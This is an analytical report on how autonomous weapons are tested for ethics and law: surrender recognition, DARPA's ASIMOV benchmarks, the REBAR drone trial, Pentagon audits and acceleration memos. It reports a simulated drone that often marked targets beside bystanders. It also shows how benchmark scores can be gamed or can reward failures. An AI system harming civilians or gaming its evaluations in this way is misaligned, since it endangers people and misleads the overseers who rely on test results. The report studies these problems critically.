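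Deveraux replies that a machine could learn the typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and presence in an enemy-held area. That would work in many cases, but the fighter on the ground in the trench shows all three signs. Deveraux expects technology to deal with surrender eventually and points out that autonomous weapons don't have to target people on foot. Robert Sparrow concedes that a weapon unable to recognise surrender could still be ethical in roles where surrender seldom arises.

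### The legal review

Lawyers reviewing a new weapon under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target.

Lawyers reviewing a rifle need to know how accurate it is and what wounds it causes. The soldier decides whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that decision, so lawyers also need to know what the weapon attacks by mistake and under which conditions. If testers report only that a drone recognises 95 percent of fighters, the lawyers cannot tell whether it also attacks wounded ones. That figure might even rise if the drone attacked everyone in uniform.

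A review can approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only against ships far from shipping lanes. But it covers the weapon and its expected use, not each attack. A drone that passed could still be used in an unlawful strike if a commander sent it into a crowded market, so somebody has to judge proportionality again for each attack.

Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon's software must change before the weapon counts as new. Lawyers would need new test results to notice that a retrained model had started attacking people the old one would not have attacked. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot check whether the lawyers had good data or how they interpreted it.

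### Finding the decision that went wrong

If the drone in a trial attacks a dummy posed like the fighter in the trench, testers need the software's records to find out which part failed, as with the munition that dived on a truck surrounded by dummies. Sparrow and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, sort the possible faults into flawed perception, poor reasoning and bad choices.

A less obvious possibility is that the engineers never gave the software a category for surrender, which the paper calls an incomplete world model. The software's record of the scene could then be accurate but contain nothing that would make it hold fire.

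Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system understands the situation correctly. The people who set those goals therefore decide which choices count as good. If they wrote "destroy all fighters in the trench" and forgot about prisoners, an attack that killed prisoners along with the fighters would count as a good choice. When experts disagree about an attack, the method can at least show whether they disagree about what the drone could have seen or about what it should have done.

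The paper also separates faults that engineers can fix from those they can only trade for other faults. Its example is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which ignored radar returns from stationary objects because responding to them would have caused frequent needless stops. Similarly, making a surrender detector more sensitive will spare more people who are surrendering, but also more fighters who then shoot someone.

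### DARPA's attempt to build a benchmark

DARPA's ASIMOV programme is the most ambitious attempt to measure ethical performance. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the agency asks for a way to score how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. Engineers already use numbered readiness levels to describe how mature a technology is, and DARPA wants similar levels for autonomy. The programme's contractors build simulators and scoring methods and try them on existing software, but it does not develop weapons.

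The call's two main targets for these benchmarks are for coverage and repeatability. Coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score, should reach 80 percent in the first year and 95 percent in the second. Repeatability, how consistently it scores near-identical scenarios, should reach 68 percent and then 95 percent. If 50 slightly different versions of a scenario produce the same score 30 times, repeatability is 60 percent.

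A benchmark could meet the targets for coverage and repeatability and still be wrong about ethics. For example, one that gave every weapon a 5 in every scenario would have perfect coverage and repeatability. DARPA defines repeatability as returning the "correct level", but in its worked example it only counts matching scores, and in its example of coverage it accepts a result produced "without outputting an error". The people who review the scores have to judge whether they are right. An ethics group advises and a government team evaluates the benchmarks, so the government's view presumably prevails if the two disagree.

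When DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

### A number for the law and a letter for ethics

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a score for each of the Pentagon's five principles, for use by test organisations and commanders. The researchers are from Georgia Tech, Penn State and Lockheed Martin, which holds one of the seven contracts. A 0 means the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers show percentage improvements on that minimum. A letter can follow for ethical abilities beyond the law, such as A for deliberately keeping civilian deaths as low as possible, even when this somewhat disadvantages the attacker.

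In the paper's example, a drone is allowed to attack enemy convoys inside marked zones. It finds a convoy with a hospital close by to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Testers would simulate many versions of the scene. The final score would combine how difficult the scene is, what the weapon's design and test documents show it can do, and how it behaves in the simulation. The paper reports no scores for any weapon.

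A military lawyer decides what counts as level 1, the legal minimum. Higher scores are percentages above that minimum, so they shift if two lawyers set it differently, and the paper has no procedure for resolving the disagreement. It is also unclear what a percentage improvement would mean for surrender, because the lawyer would first have to decide how often a lawful weapon may kill surrendering people by mistake. The law makes some allowance for honest mistakes but gives no rate.

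Arkin and colleagues also describe proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires, whereas the treaty rule compares civilian harm with military advantage. The drone could therefore pass a test built on their wording by using the smallest bomb that would destroy the convoy, even if that bomb killed too many people in the hospital.

### A drone that recognised bystanders and ignored them

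*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed published result. DARPA funded the work, probably through ASIMOV, since several of the researchers are at Kitware, one of that programme's seven contractors. Duality AI, which makes the simulator they used, had also announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

The team broke the five principles into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. It then tested a simulated quadcopter that searched an area for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marked them. The 215 versions of the scenario varied in the drone's approach, how well things were hidden, and how many civilians were present and how close they were.

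The drone was good at classifying civilians, enemy forces and other objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier versions, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. This finding is useful because the drone would have passed a test of recognition alone. It is not surprising, though, since the conditions they list for marking a target concern confidence, repeated views and consistent labels, not bystanders.

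The rule that the drone broke was also simpler than proportionality. The drone was not supposed to mark any target near bystanders, whereas a commander might lawfully accept some risk to one bystander to destroy a radar guiding missiles onto a city. The researchers chose the rule, and users of the benchmark can adjust how it rates difficulty. Two experts who disagree can each produce their own version of the benchmark and get different scores for the same drone.

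The benchmark's ratings of ethical difficulty partly reflect poor visibility. In the paper's sample table for spotting vehicles, difficulty depends on rain, fog, altitude and time of day. That scale would rate a case involving a child soldier as easy in bright sunshine, even though the ethical decision is hard.

Failing a check can also raise a drone's score. The score is the difficulty of the easiest check the drone passes, and a separate confidence figure records the share of checks it passed. In the paper's worked example, a drone takes three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. It passes all three in the first run and scores 30. In the second run it fails only the easiest check and scores 50. Its average is 40, compared with 30 if it had passed everything. The confidence figure drops to 83 percent, so an official has to read both numbers.

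Because the confidence figure is an average, a drone can score high despite a serious failure. If each of the 135 items counted equally, a drone that failed only the item on bystanders would still score 99 percent.

### Choosing the weights

Combining several ethical measures into one score requires weights, and the choice of weights can decide the result. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) show this with invented data in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They are at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor. They compared two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first averaged 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second averaged 8 and 10. They then calculated the weights in three ways.

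| Basis for the weights | Weight on protecting forces | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the simulation data | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison with the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Gap between the data and an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The last method reverses the ranking. With these averages, the first scenario ranks highest whenever protecting forces gets more than about 46 percent of the weight, and reasonable people could easily disagree about whether it should get that much.

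None of the three methods accounts for how much a civilian's life matters. Akay and colleagues give less weight to a measure that hardly varies, so casualties contribute less to the decision if they are high in every scenario. That makes sense for choosing between equally deadly options, but it would be a bad way to decide whether any of them is acceptable. In the method that uses an expert's expectations, proportionality got a weight of 93 percent because the simulation differed from what the expert expected, not because the expert considered proportionality more important. The researchers assume that a commander has already approved the measures and their ranges, and they want a person to choose the final course of action. But they also suggest that a weapon could itself use the method when deciding whether to fire.

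Testers can measure the weights a machine already uses instead of choosing them. Suppose the drone in the trench estimates a probability p that the fighter is surrendering. Let K be the harm of killing someone who is surrendering, and S the harm of sparing someone who then fights on. The drone should attack only if p × K is less than (1 − p) × S, which means p must be below S/(K + S). If trials show that it attacks whenever p is below 10 percent, its weights make killing someone who is surrendering nine times as bad as sparing someone who fights on. At a threshold of 1 percent, the ratio would be 99.

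In a similar test for emergency medicine, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) compared language models' decisions about patients with the models' own estimates of the risks to work out what trade-off each model was making. The trade-offs varied considerably between models and even between settings of one model, and clinicians could not easily guess them. Telling a model which trade-off to make helped, but not reliably. The Claude models, for example, moved in the right direction but generally not far enough.

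A test can therefore show a commander or a lawyer that the drone uses a ratio of 9, and repeating the test after an update can show whether the ratio has changed. They can then argue whether 9 is acceptable. This only works if the drone's probabilities are accurate, because a drone that wrongly puts the chance of surrender at 2 percent will attack under almost any reasonable ratio.

### Matching a machine to a person

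DARPA's In the Moment programme uses medical triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first. It assumes that hard decisions can have several right answers, so researchers measure how a particular person decides and set an AI to decide in the same way, rather than looking for the best answer. DARPA planned to show experts the decisions of these AIs, ordinary AIs and a human professional without revealing which was which. The experts would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

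The researchers measure traits such as how far a medic favours members of the same unit, or patients who were not to blame for what happened. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes how they chose an earlier set of traits from published research and interviews with triage experts. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), which uses the earlier set, the more seriously injured patient is a thief. The ordinary model treats the thief first because of those injuries, and the researchers compare it with a version set to give great weight to what patients deserve.

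In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 US military medical staff. Required to choose between an AI matched to a person's traits and an ordinary one, they picked the matched AI 85 percent of the time. People also trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

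These results show that medics prefer an AI that shares their priorities, but not that those priorities are good. The method treats whatever the individual medic would do as the right answer, so two medics who disagree can each have a different AI. The first Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so an AI that copied a medic's preference for treating comrades before more badly wounded enemies would match the medic well but break the convention. The same method applied to weapons could give two commanders drones that treated the fighter in the trench differently, although both commanders are under the same law.

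People's willingness to delegate a decision is also poor evidence that they should. The earlier experiments on operators showed how readily people accept a machine's advice when it is only a guess. The 85 percent figure comes from a comparison of two AIs, so it does not show that medics would prefer either one to a human colleague.

The work is nevertheless moving towards less supervision. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase, which began in April 2025, includes delegating decisions with no human overseeing them and extends the method to cybersecurity. Britain ran trials that October with virtual-reality casualties. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by the British defence laboratory Dstl, does not give the results.

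### Comparing the weapon with a soldier

Testers can also use trained people as the standard for a right answer. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring how well qualified operators do a task and requiring the machine to match or beat them. This seems fair, since people make mistakes too. The method works best for tasks that already have a pass mark, such as identifying vehicles. The guidebook warns that suitable human standards may not exist, that some need expert interpretation, and that its tools for applying them are still in development.

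Suppose testers show soldiers and the drone 20 video clips of people surrendering. The soldiers wrongly shoot in three clips on average and the drone in one. With only 20 clips, the drone's true error rate could still be as high as 22 percent, which would be worse than the soldiers' 15 percent. The kind of mistake matters too. If the drone's one error was on the only clip of someone lying wounded, it might attack nearly every wounded person it encounters.

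The comparison also depends on what the soldiers are allowed to do. If they may only watch a clip and press a button, they cannot shout, take cover or move closer, so the test makes them look worse than they are. A fairer trial would give each side its normal equipment and options, and compare how many people in each group survived.

To test judgements of proportionality, experts would first have to agree on the answers. Suppose ten military lawyers consider a strike and six would allow it. If testers record the majority view as correct, a drone that attacks gets full marks for a decision that four lawyers thought illegal. Testers would do better to record the split. They could score the drone strictly on cases where nearly all the lawyers agree, and on the others check only that it holds fire or asks for instructions. The drone would then miss some lawful attacks, and an enemy could exploit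 its caution by keeping to situations that lawyers dispute, but testers would not be treating a disputed judgement as settled.

### Whether a good score should be enough

Even if engineers eventually built a drone that handled surrender better than soldiers do, people who accepted this would still disagree about whether to use it.

Arkin and colleagues want scores that give commanders "justified confidence" that a weapon will follow the law and the commander's values in a particular use. On this view, testers would have actors surrender in the trench in many ways, including lying down, with one arm raised, at night and in smoke. If the drone did well enough, officials could approve it for trenches. If not, they might still allow it to attack radars. This test is weak because the actors know that the drone is unarmed and have read instructions on how to surrender. A frightened person with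 a broken arm may do something that nobody staged. An enemy may also fake a surrender, and training the drone to resist that trick could make it more likely to kill people who are really surrendering.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict. It would allow others under human supervision, with limits on targets, time, area and situation. These rules would prohibit sending the drone to the trench, whatever its score. Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that letting one decide to kill violates human dignity.

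One objection to a ban is that more people would die under it if the drone really did kill fewer surrendering people. Opponents of such weapons can answer that the drone won't perform as well in a real war as in the laboratory, a prediction that evidence could confirm or refute. They can also answer that being killed by a machine's decision is a wrong in itself, even if fewer people die. Tests can't confirm or refute this second claim, and people who care only about the number of deaths will not accept it.

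Deveraux thinks both sides pay too much attention to the last moments of an attack. On this view, people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and choose when and where to use them. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the commander has exercised the judgement that policy requires. Deveraux compares this with artillery, since a shell in flight cannot recognise a surrender either.

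Comparing an autonomous drone to an artillery shell works for a short attack, but the comparison gets worse the longer the drone searches. Suppose each fighter in a trench has a 1 percent chance per minute of surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. The chance that a given fighter is no longer a lawful target is then 1 percent when a shell lands after one minute, and 26 percent when a drone arrives after 30 minutes of searching. The commander's judgement was sound at launch, but it did not cover a fighter who surrendered 20 minutes later.

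Deveraux's partial answer is to restrict the mission. Policy could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones, and staffs could use a checklist that includes the area and how long the weapon may go without human contact. But Deveraux would rather forbid a few specific actions than limit the weapons to a short list of easy targets. Deveraux also argues that a unit about to be overrun can accept less certainty about what it is shooting at.

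None of the published tests comes close to showing that a drone can judge the fighter in the trench correctly, so there is currently no good case for approving unsupervised drone attacks on people on foot. The case for weapons that attack radars or warships is much stronger, because most of what they have to judge is measurable. Better results would give Arkin and Deveraux a reason to widen the permitted uses, but would probably not change Human Rights Watch's position.

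### What a commander has to be told

In 2019 the governments in the UN talks agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This leaves open which person is responsible, and Human Rights Watch argues that it may be nobody. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but a drone cannot commit a crime, and the commander may have been unable to foresee what it did.

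Whether a commander could have foreseen that a drone would kill wounded fighters depends largely on what the testers report. If they report only that the drone "meets its requirement, with 94 percent correct engagements", a commander who sends it into a trench has no reason to expect it to kill the wounded. If they report that it attacked 11 of 40 dummies posed as wounded people, and that they never tested it at night, a commander who sends it at night into a trench full of wounded fighters has taken a known risk and can fairly be asked to justify it.

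To make that possible, a report should include:

- the software version, and what has changed since the trials;
- the conditions that testers tried, with the number of trials and failures in each, and the conditions they did not try;
- every unintended attack, even if engineers believe they have fixed the cause;
- what the weapon does when it is uncertain or loses its link;
- how long after launch the commander's information is likely to stay valid;
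- who decided which attacks were correct, and where those people disagreed.

The commander also needs a version of this information that a tired person can read in a few minutes, with the known dangers first. A 400-page report that mentions the wounded in an appendix would protect the testers more than anyone in the trench.

C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published the monograph, argues that explainability probably matters more than accuracy in a weapon's decisions, because explanations let commanders assess risk. Deveraux doubts that engineers can always explain learned models and expects the Pentagon to rely more on audits afterwards. A commander can know that a model fails on people lying down without understanding its internal workings, but an investigator may well need to understand them, so the weapon's records have to survive the attack or reach someone beforehand.

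Deveraux wants mistakes to be investigated by people with the technical skill to find the cause, and suggests a shared database of mishaps like the one for military aviation. An investigation would not automatically end a commander's career, which should encourage honest reporting. But it should cover more than the commander, because according to the Department of Defense guidebook, unethical use can also result when testers fail to report the full range of conditions or programme managers misunderstand the risks.

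When troops badly want a system, testers should list in writing the conditions they haven't tested and the faults they can't explain before it leaves testing. The officials who approve it should sign for those risks by name, and the commander should record why the operation could not wait. If the system then kills the wrong people in a condition that testers had flagged, whoever accepted that risk is responsible. If someone removed the warning from the report to speed up delivery, that person bears much of the responsibility.

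## What audits and surveys say about practice

Most public documents on testing military AI set out what programmes should do. Public evidence of actual practice is much scarcer, because test results and reviews are often secret. The best outside evidence comes from auditors who asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each.

### Ten projects

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. The policy is meant to put the five ethical principles into practice. It follows a May 2021 memo whose six tenets cover oversight, the trust of the troops who use AI, care throughout a product's life, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and a trained workforce.

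From June to August 2025, the auditors surveyed the department's five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said that no requirement for their project did |
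| Continuous monitoring of the AI's outputs after fielding | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The first result matters most to testers, because they usually judge a system against its requirements. If the requirements for a target-recognition program specify only how many launchers it should find, a tester who discovers that it also picks out drilling rigs has no basis in them for failing it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, describes this result more loosely, saying that the requirements weren't "aligned" with the tenets. On that wording, some of the four projects might have had requirements that partly met the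 tenets.

The four offices that had identified no risks may be more worrying than the six that had, because it is hard to prepare for an unidentified risk. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some of the projects were at an early stage. It is reasonable for an official not to know who would monitor a project that may never reach the troops. Being at an early stage is a weaker excuse for the missing requirements, because programmes are supposed to write those first.

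Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The auditors did not choose the ten at random, and they warn against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The survey does show that the gaps exist, and officials had little reason to invent them. Their more flattering answers deserve more caution, because a component can set up an oversight body "in guidance" before any oversight has taken place.

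It is also unclear how well the survey's findings apply to autonomous weapons. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, but a program that finds targets for an analyst is not an autonomous weapon.

Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, so project managers could ignore some of them without breaking a binding rule. They have less freedom with autonomous weapons, which must follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy under Directive 3000.09, as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* notes. If one of the four projects without matching requirements were an autonomous weapon, its managers would have a harder time explaining the omission to the officials who review it.

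*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the review, reports that a Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data or algorithms. Both practical obstacles would matter for the munition in the valley, because its target images would probably be classified, and testers who could not find out what the training data contained would not know that drilling rigs were missing.

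### Three people in ten jobs

In 2022 the Pentagon turned the tenets into a plan with 64 lines of effort. Military Times reported that 29 of them were still incomplete by April 2026. This count treats all tasks as equal, but finding people to lead the work is much easier than developing a test for fairness. According to GAO, naming or hiring those leaders was one of the first tasks that components completed.

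The division in charge of the plan had permission from 2023 to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while their office was restructuring. The division's staff are supposed to provide guidance and tools to the Pentagon's components, which are responsible for checking the 378 projects. With only three people in this role, the Army and the Navy are more likely to work out separate answers to the same problem.

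A council where the components could have compared answers did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that they had been busy with other work, including a guide to generative AI. Meanwhile, four components had problems that they thought collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble obtaining other components' practices while it set up its own oversight. Six of the ten components surveyed said that more sharing would help them apply the tenets, according to Military Times.

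The auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, a spokesperson for the auditors told KJZZ.

One change could help. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. The people who interpret the ethical principles now have the same boss as the people who decide how to test for them. But the AI office used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, so it has lost some seniority.

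### What testers lack

Specialists have disagreed about which part of the problem is most serious. In January 2021 the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held a workshop on operational testing of AI. ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024) reports that participants saw lack of attention to the human element as the greatest challenge. At the 2022 workshop cited in the Department of Defense guidebook, participants rated safety the most critical challenge.

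The two workshops brought together different groups to discuss somewhat different subjects, so the results do not mean that anyone fixed the human element in between. The two concerns also overlap. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a safety problem largely because of how the Army had trained them to treat the computer's label. Both workshops collected opinions, which help in deciding where to look but do not measure how well programmes test.

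*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the offices responsible for ethical policy work with engineers to turn words like "equitable" into something testers can measure. It also recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors a common set of validated simulators. If every programme builds its own, each has to pay for a model of the same enemy radar, and two munitions may get different scores because one team made its simulated radar easier to fool.

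Another recommendation is that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI that raises new testing problems. This is meant to address what CNAS calls "hidden AI", a learned component that testers or users don't know is there. Suppose a supplier replaces a munition's image stabiliser with a learned one and describes it as a camera upgrade. Testers might repeat the vibration test but skip the recognition tests, even though the new stabiliser could sharpen the image of a rig's folded mast so that it looks more like a missile tube. The Air Force's complaint about proprietary models suggests that this difficulty arises in practice.

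CNAS also thinks some test rules are too strict. Many of them protect a crew, which a drone doesn't have, so CNAS recommends revising safety policies to make tests more efficient. That seems right for a small drone over an empty range, but looser rules would not protect people near a drone, such as the captain whom a drone boat threw into the water in California.

The Pentagon's capacity for independent operational testing has shrunk since that study. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office did redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run the trials, but this office approves the major test plans and orders retests.

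With half the staff, the office can either examine each plan less closely or oversee fewer weapons. Some of the work may have been duplication, in which case oversight has shrunk by less than the staff has. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the cut has affected autonomous weapons, because if nobody orders a retest, there is no report of one.

### How many weapons have had a senior review

Even less is recorded about senior reviews. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. When campaigners against autonomous weapons asked how the Pentagon had used the review process, it replied in January 2023 that it could not comment on specific weapons.

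There are several possible explanations for the absence of reviews in 2019. No weapon may have been both autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or officials may have waived the review. Programme managers may also have kept a human operator in their designs to avoid review, which would mean that the policy affected designs even without any reviews.

Many weapons were also too early in development for the rule to apply. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 directive, said it does not cover early science and technology work, and Breaking Defense listed the Collaborative Combat Aircraft drones among the programmes then at that stage. Those drones have since fired missiles in tests, so a figure from 2019 is a poor guide to how many weapons need a review now.

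The exemptions could keep the number low anyway. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for weapons that protect drones depended heavily on the word "defending". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. In Kallenborn's example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval if it fired only at equipment. That condition would still allow it to fire at enemy tanks, which usually have people inside.

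The 2023 text also extended the exemption from senior review for base and ship defences to networks in which the supervisor is elsewhere. Breaking Defense notes that if the network fails, the weapon may still fire although nobody can see what it is doing. That could save a base whose enemy jams the network before an attack, but it could also lead to a repeat of the Patriot accidents with nobody at the console. Because of the exemption, any check on whether testers had tried cutting the network would have to come from someone other than top officials.

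The 2026 defence authorisation act has a provision on notifying Congress of waivers, so Congress may eventually get a better count of those, at least. The public would learn the number only if someone published it.

### Orders to move faster

Pentagon leaders pressed for speed while these gaps remained. According to GAO, Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing and set new timelines for development. It also called for measuring how new AI affects missions. That could encourage useful tests, since a model that scores well on stored images may not help a unit in the field. But a measure of missions completed would not include a civilian truck hit along the way unless evaluators also counted such harm.

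Hegseth explained the priority in a speech at SpaceX that month, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April is more cautious than its vision of AI starting actions suggests. It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. These warnings are consistent with the experiments on operators, but they give testers no standard for how many wrong labels a tired officer should catch.

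The counter-drone memo of September 2026 has more direct consequences for officials who hesitate. It limits repeat safety reviews and requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give written reasons for any refusal. If they do not act within 30 days, the request goes to Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information. These details come from *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that, under a corrected version from November, delays and refusals go on record as a "risk of inaction".

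There is a fair argument for the memo's approach. Under the system-safety standard, an official who accepts a dangerous weapon already has to sign for the risk, but one who left a base undefended might not have had to sign anything. The memo requires a record of both choices. It also creates a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, through which a warning from one base could reach the others. It does not authorise anyone to compromise safety.

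However, the deadline encourages approval. An official who has doubts about a gun on day 29 can approve it, refuse it in writing, or have the request go to the Secretary's office. Approval will often be the easiest option, especially if the official only suspects a fault and would need six more weeks of trials to prove it.

Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, the plan for a command for autonomous warfare, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it drops. They promised not to declare systems ready "on paper". MeriTalk notes that they did not specify in their letter when operational testing will begin.

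The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start in October 2027, which leaves little time to work this out. A memo of 30 November gives the project until the end of December to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and states that Hegseth can delegate existing authority if legislation does not arrive (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

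### Who decides that a model is reliable

The January strategy also stated that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic, whose Claude models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, had such a policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that supplying them for that use would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

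Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on being able to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In October the company asked a full appeals court to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to Bot Mutiny.

The two statements hardly conflict on reliability, since Parnell did not argue that Claude could safely choose targets alone. The disagreement was over who should decide when a model is good enough. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the mission and is responsible for the result. A company can also overestimate or underestimate its product, and most companies have a stronger motive to exaggerate its reliability than to understate it.

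A lawyer who reviews a weapon needs to know what it attacks by mistake, so the word "lawful" does not settle the question. Neither statement gave an error rate. A published test could have helped, but the Pentagon's manual on operational testing leaves out generative AI, so neither side had an agreed procedure to cite.

### The cost of waiting

Officials who want faster approvals argue that people also die because of caution, since troops under drone attack every night can't wait for a perfect gun. The spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told Vincent that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026).

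An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose drones kill two people a month at a remote base, and a new automatic gun would halve the deaths. Three more people would die during three more months of testing. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the gun has a hidden fault that would make it shoot down a helicopter carrying four people, and that the tests would certainly find the fault. The tests would save 0.4 lives on average, fewer than the three lost to the delay, so the base should get the gun now.

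If the base is beside a civilian airport and the same fault could bring down an airliner with 150 people on board, the tests would save 15 lives on average. The base should then wait for the tests, even though the threat and the gun are the same. The memo's rule on repeat reviews therefore depends heavily on what officials accept as the same "use case".

The 10 percent figure is the weak point, because nobody knows it before the tests and an official under a deadline may put it at 1 percent. An interim approval with tight limits would often be better than either extreme. For example, the remote base could have the gun tonight, with helicopters kept out of its range, while testers continued their work.

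More AI could also protect civilians. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV, that automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag mistakes for a person to review. The new doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. A check that warned planners about a school next to a target would be worth having quickly. Such a check is also much easier to test than a weapon that attacks by itself, because a false warning takes up only a few minutes of somebody's time.

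Critics argue that testing need not slow the adoption of weapons. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows troops where a system works. In its 2022 strategy, the Pentagon similarly argued that trust would overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. The Patriot missile system's history supports this argument. After a Patriot shot down White's jet, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without permission, which made a weapon already in the field for years much less useful.

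In September, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies seemed to have put fast adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. The unfilled posts partly support their view, because the Pentagon could have hired seven more people without delaying any weapons.

### Combat as a test

The promise not to declare weapons ready on paper is appealing because test ranges do not fully reproduce conditions at the front, where the enemy is trying to win, the jamming is real, and crews have not slept. On the *Gettysburg*, for example, combat exposed a fleet-wide identification fault that earlier tests had not fixed. The Navy lost an aircraft and nearly killed four aviators in finding the fault this way.

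Soldiers learn much more from combat about whether a weapon can hit its targets than about whether it avoids harming other people. They notice when a munition misses a launcher because the launcher keeps firing. But if the munition destroys a drilling rig behind enemy lines, they may mistakenly record the rig as a destroyed launcher.

Suppose two companies' munitions each make 100 attacks at the front.

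| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to attack | 60% | 90% |
| Launchers destroyed | 70 | 55 |
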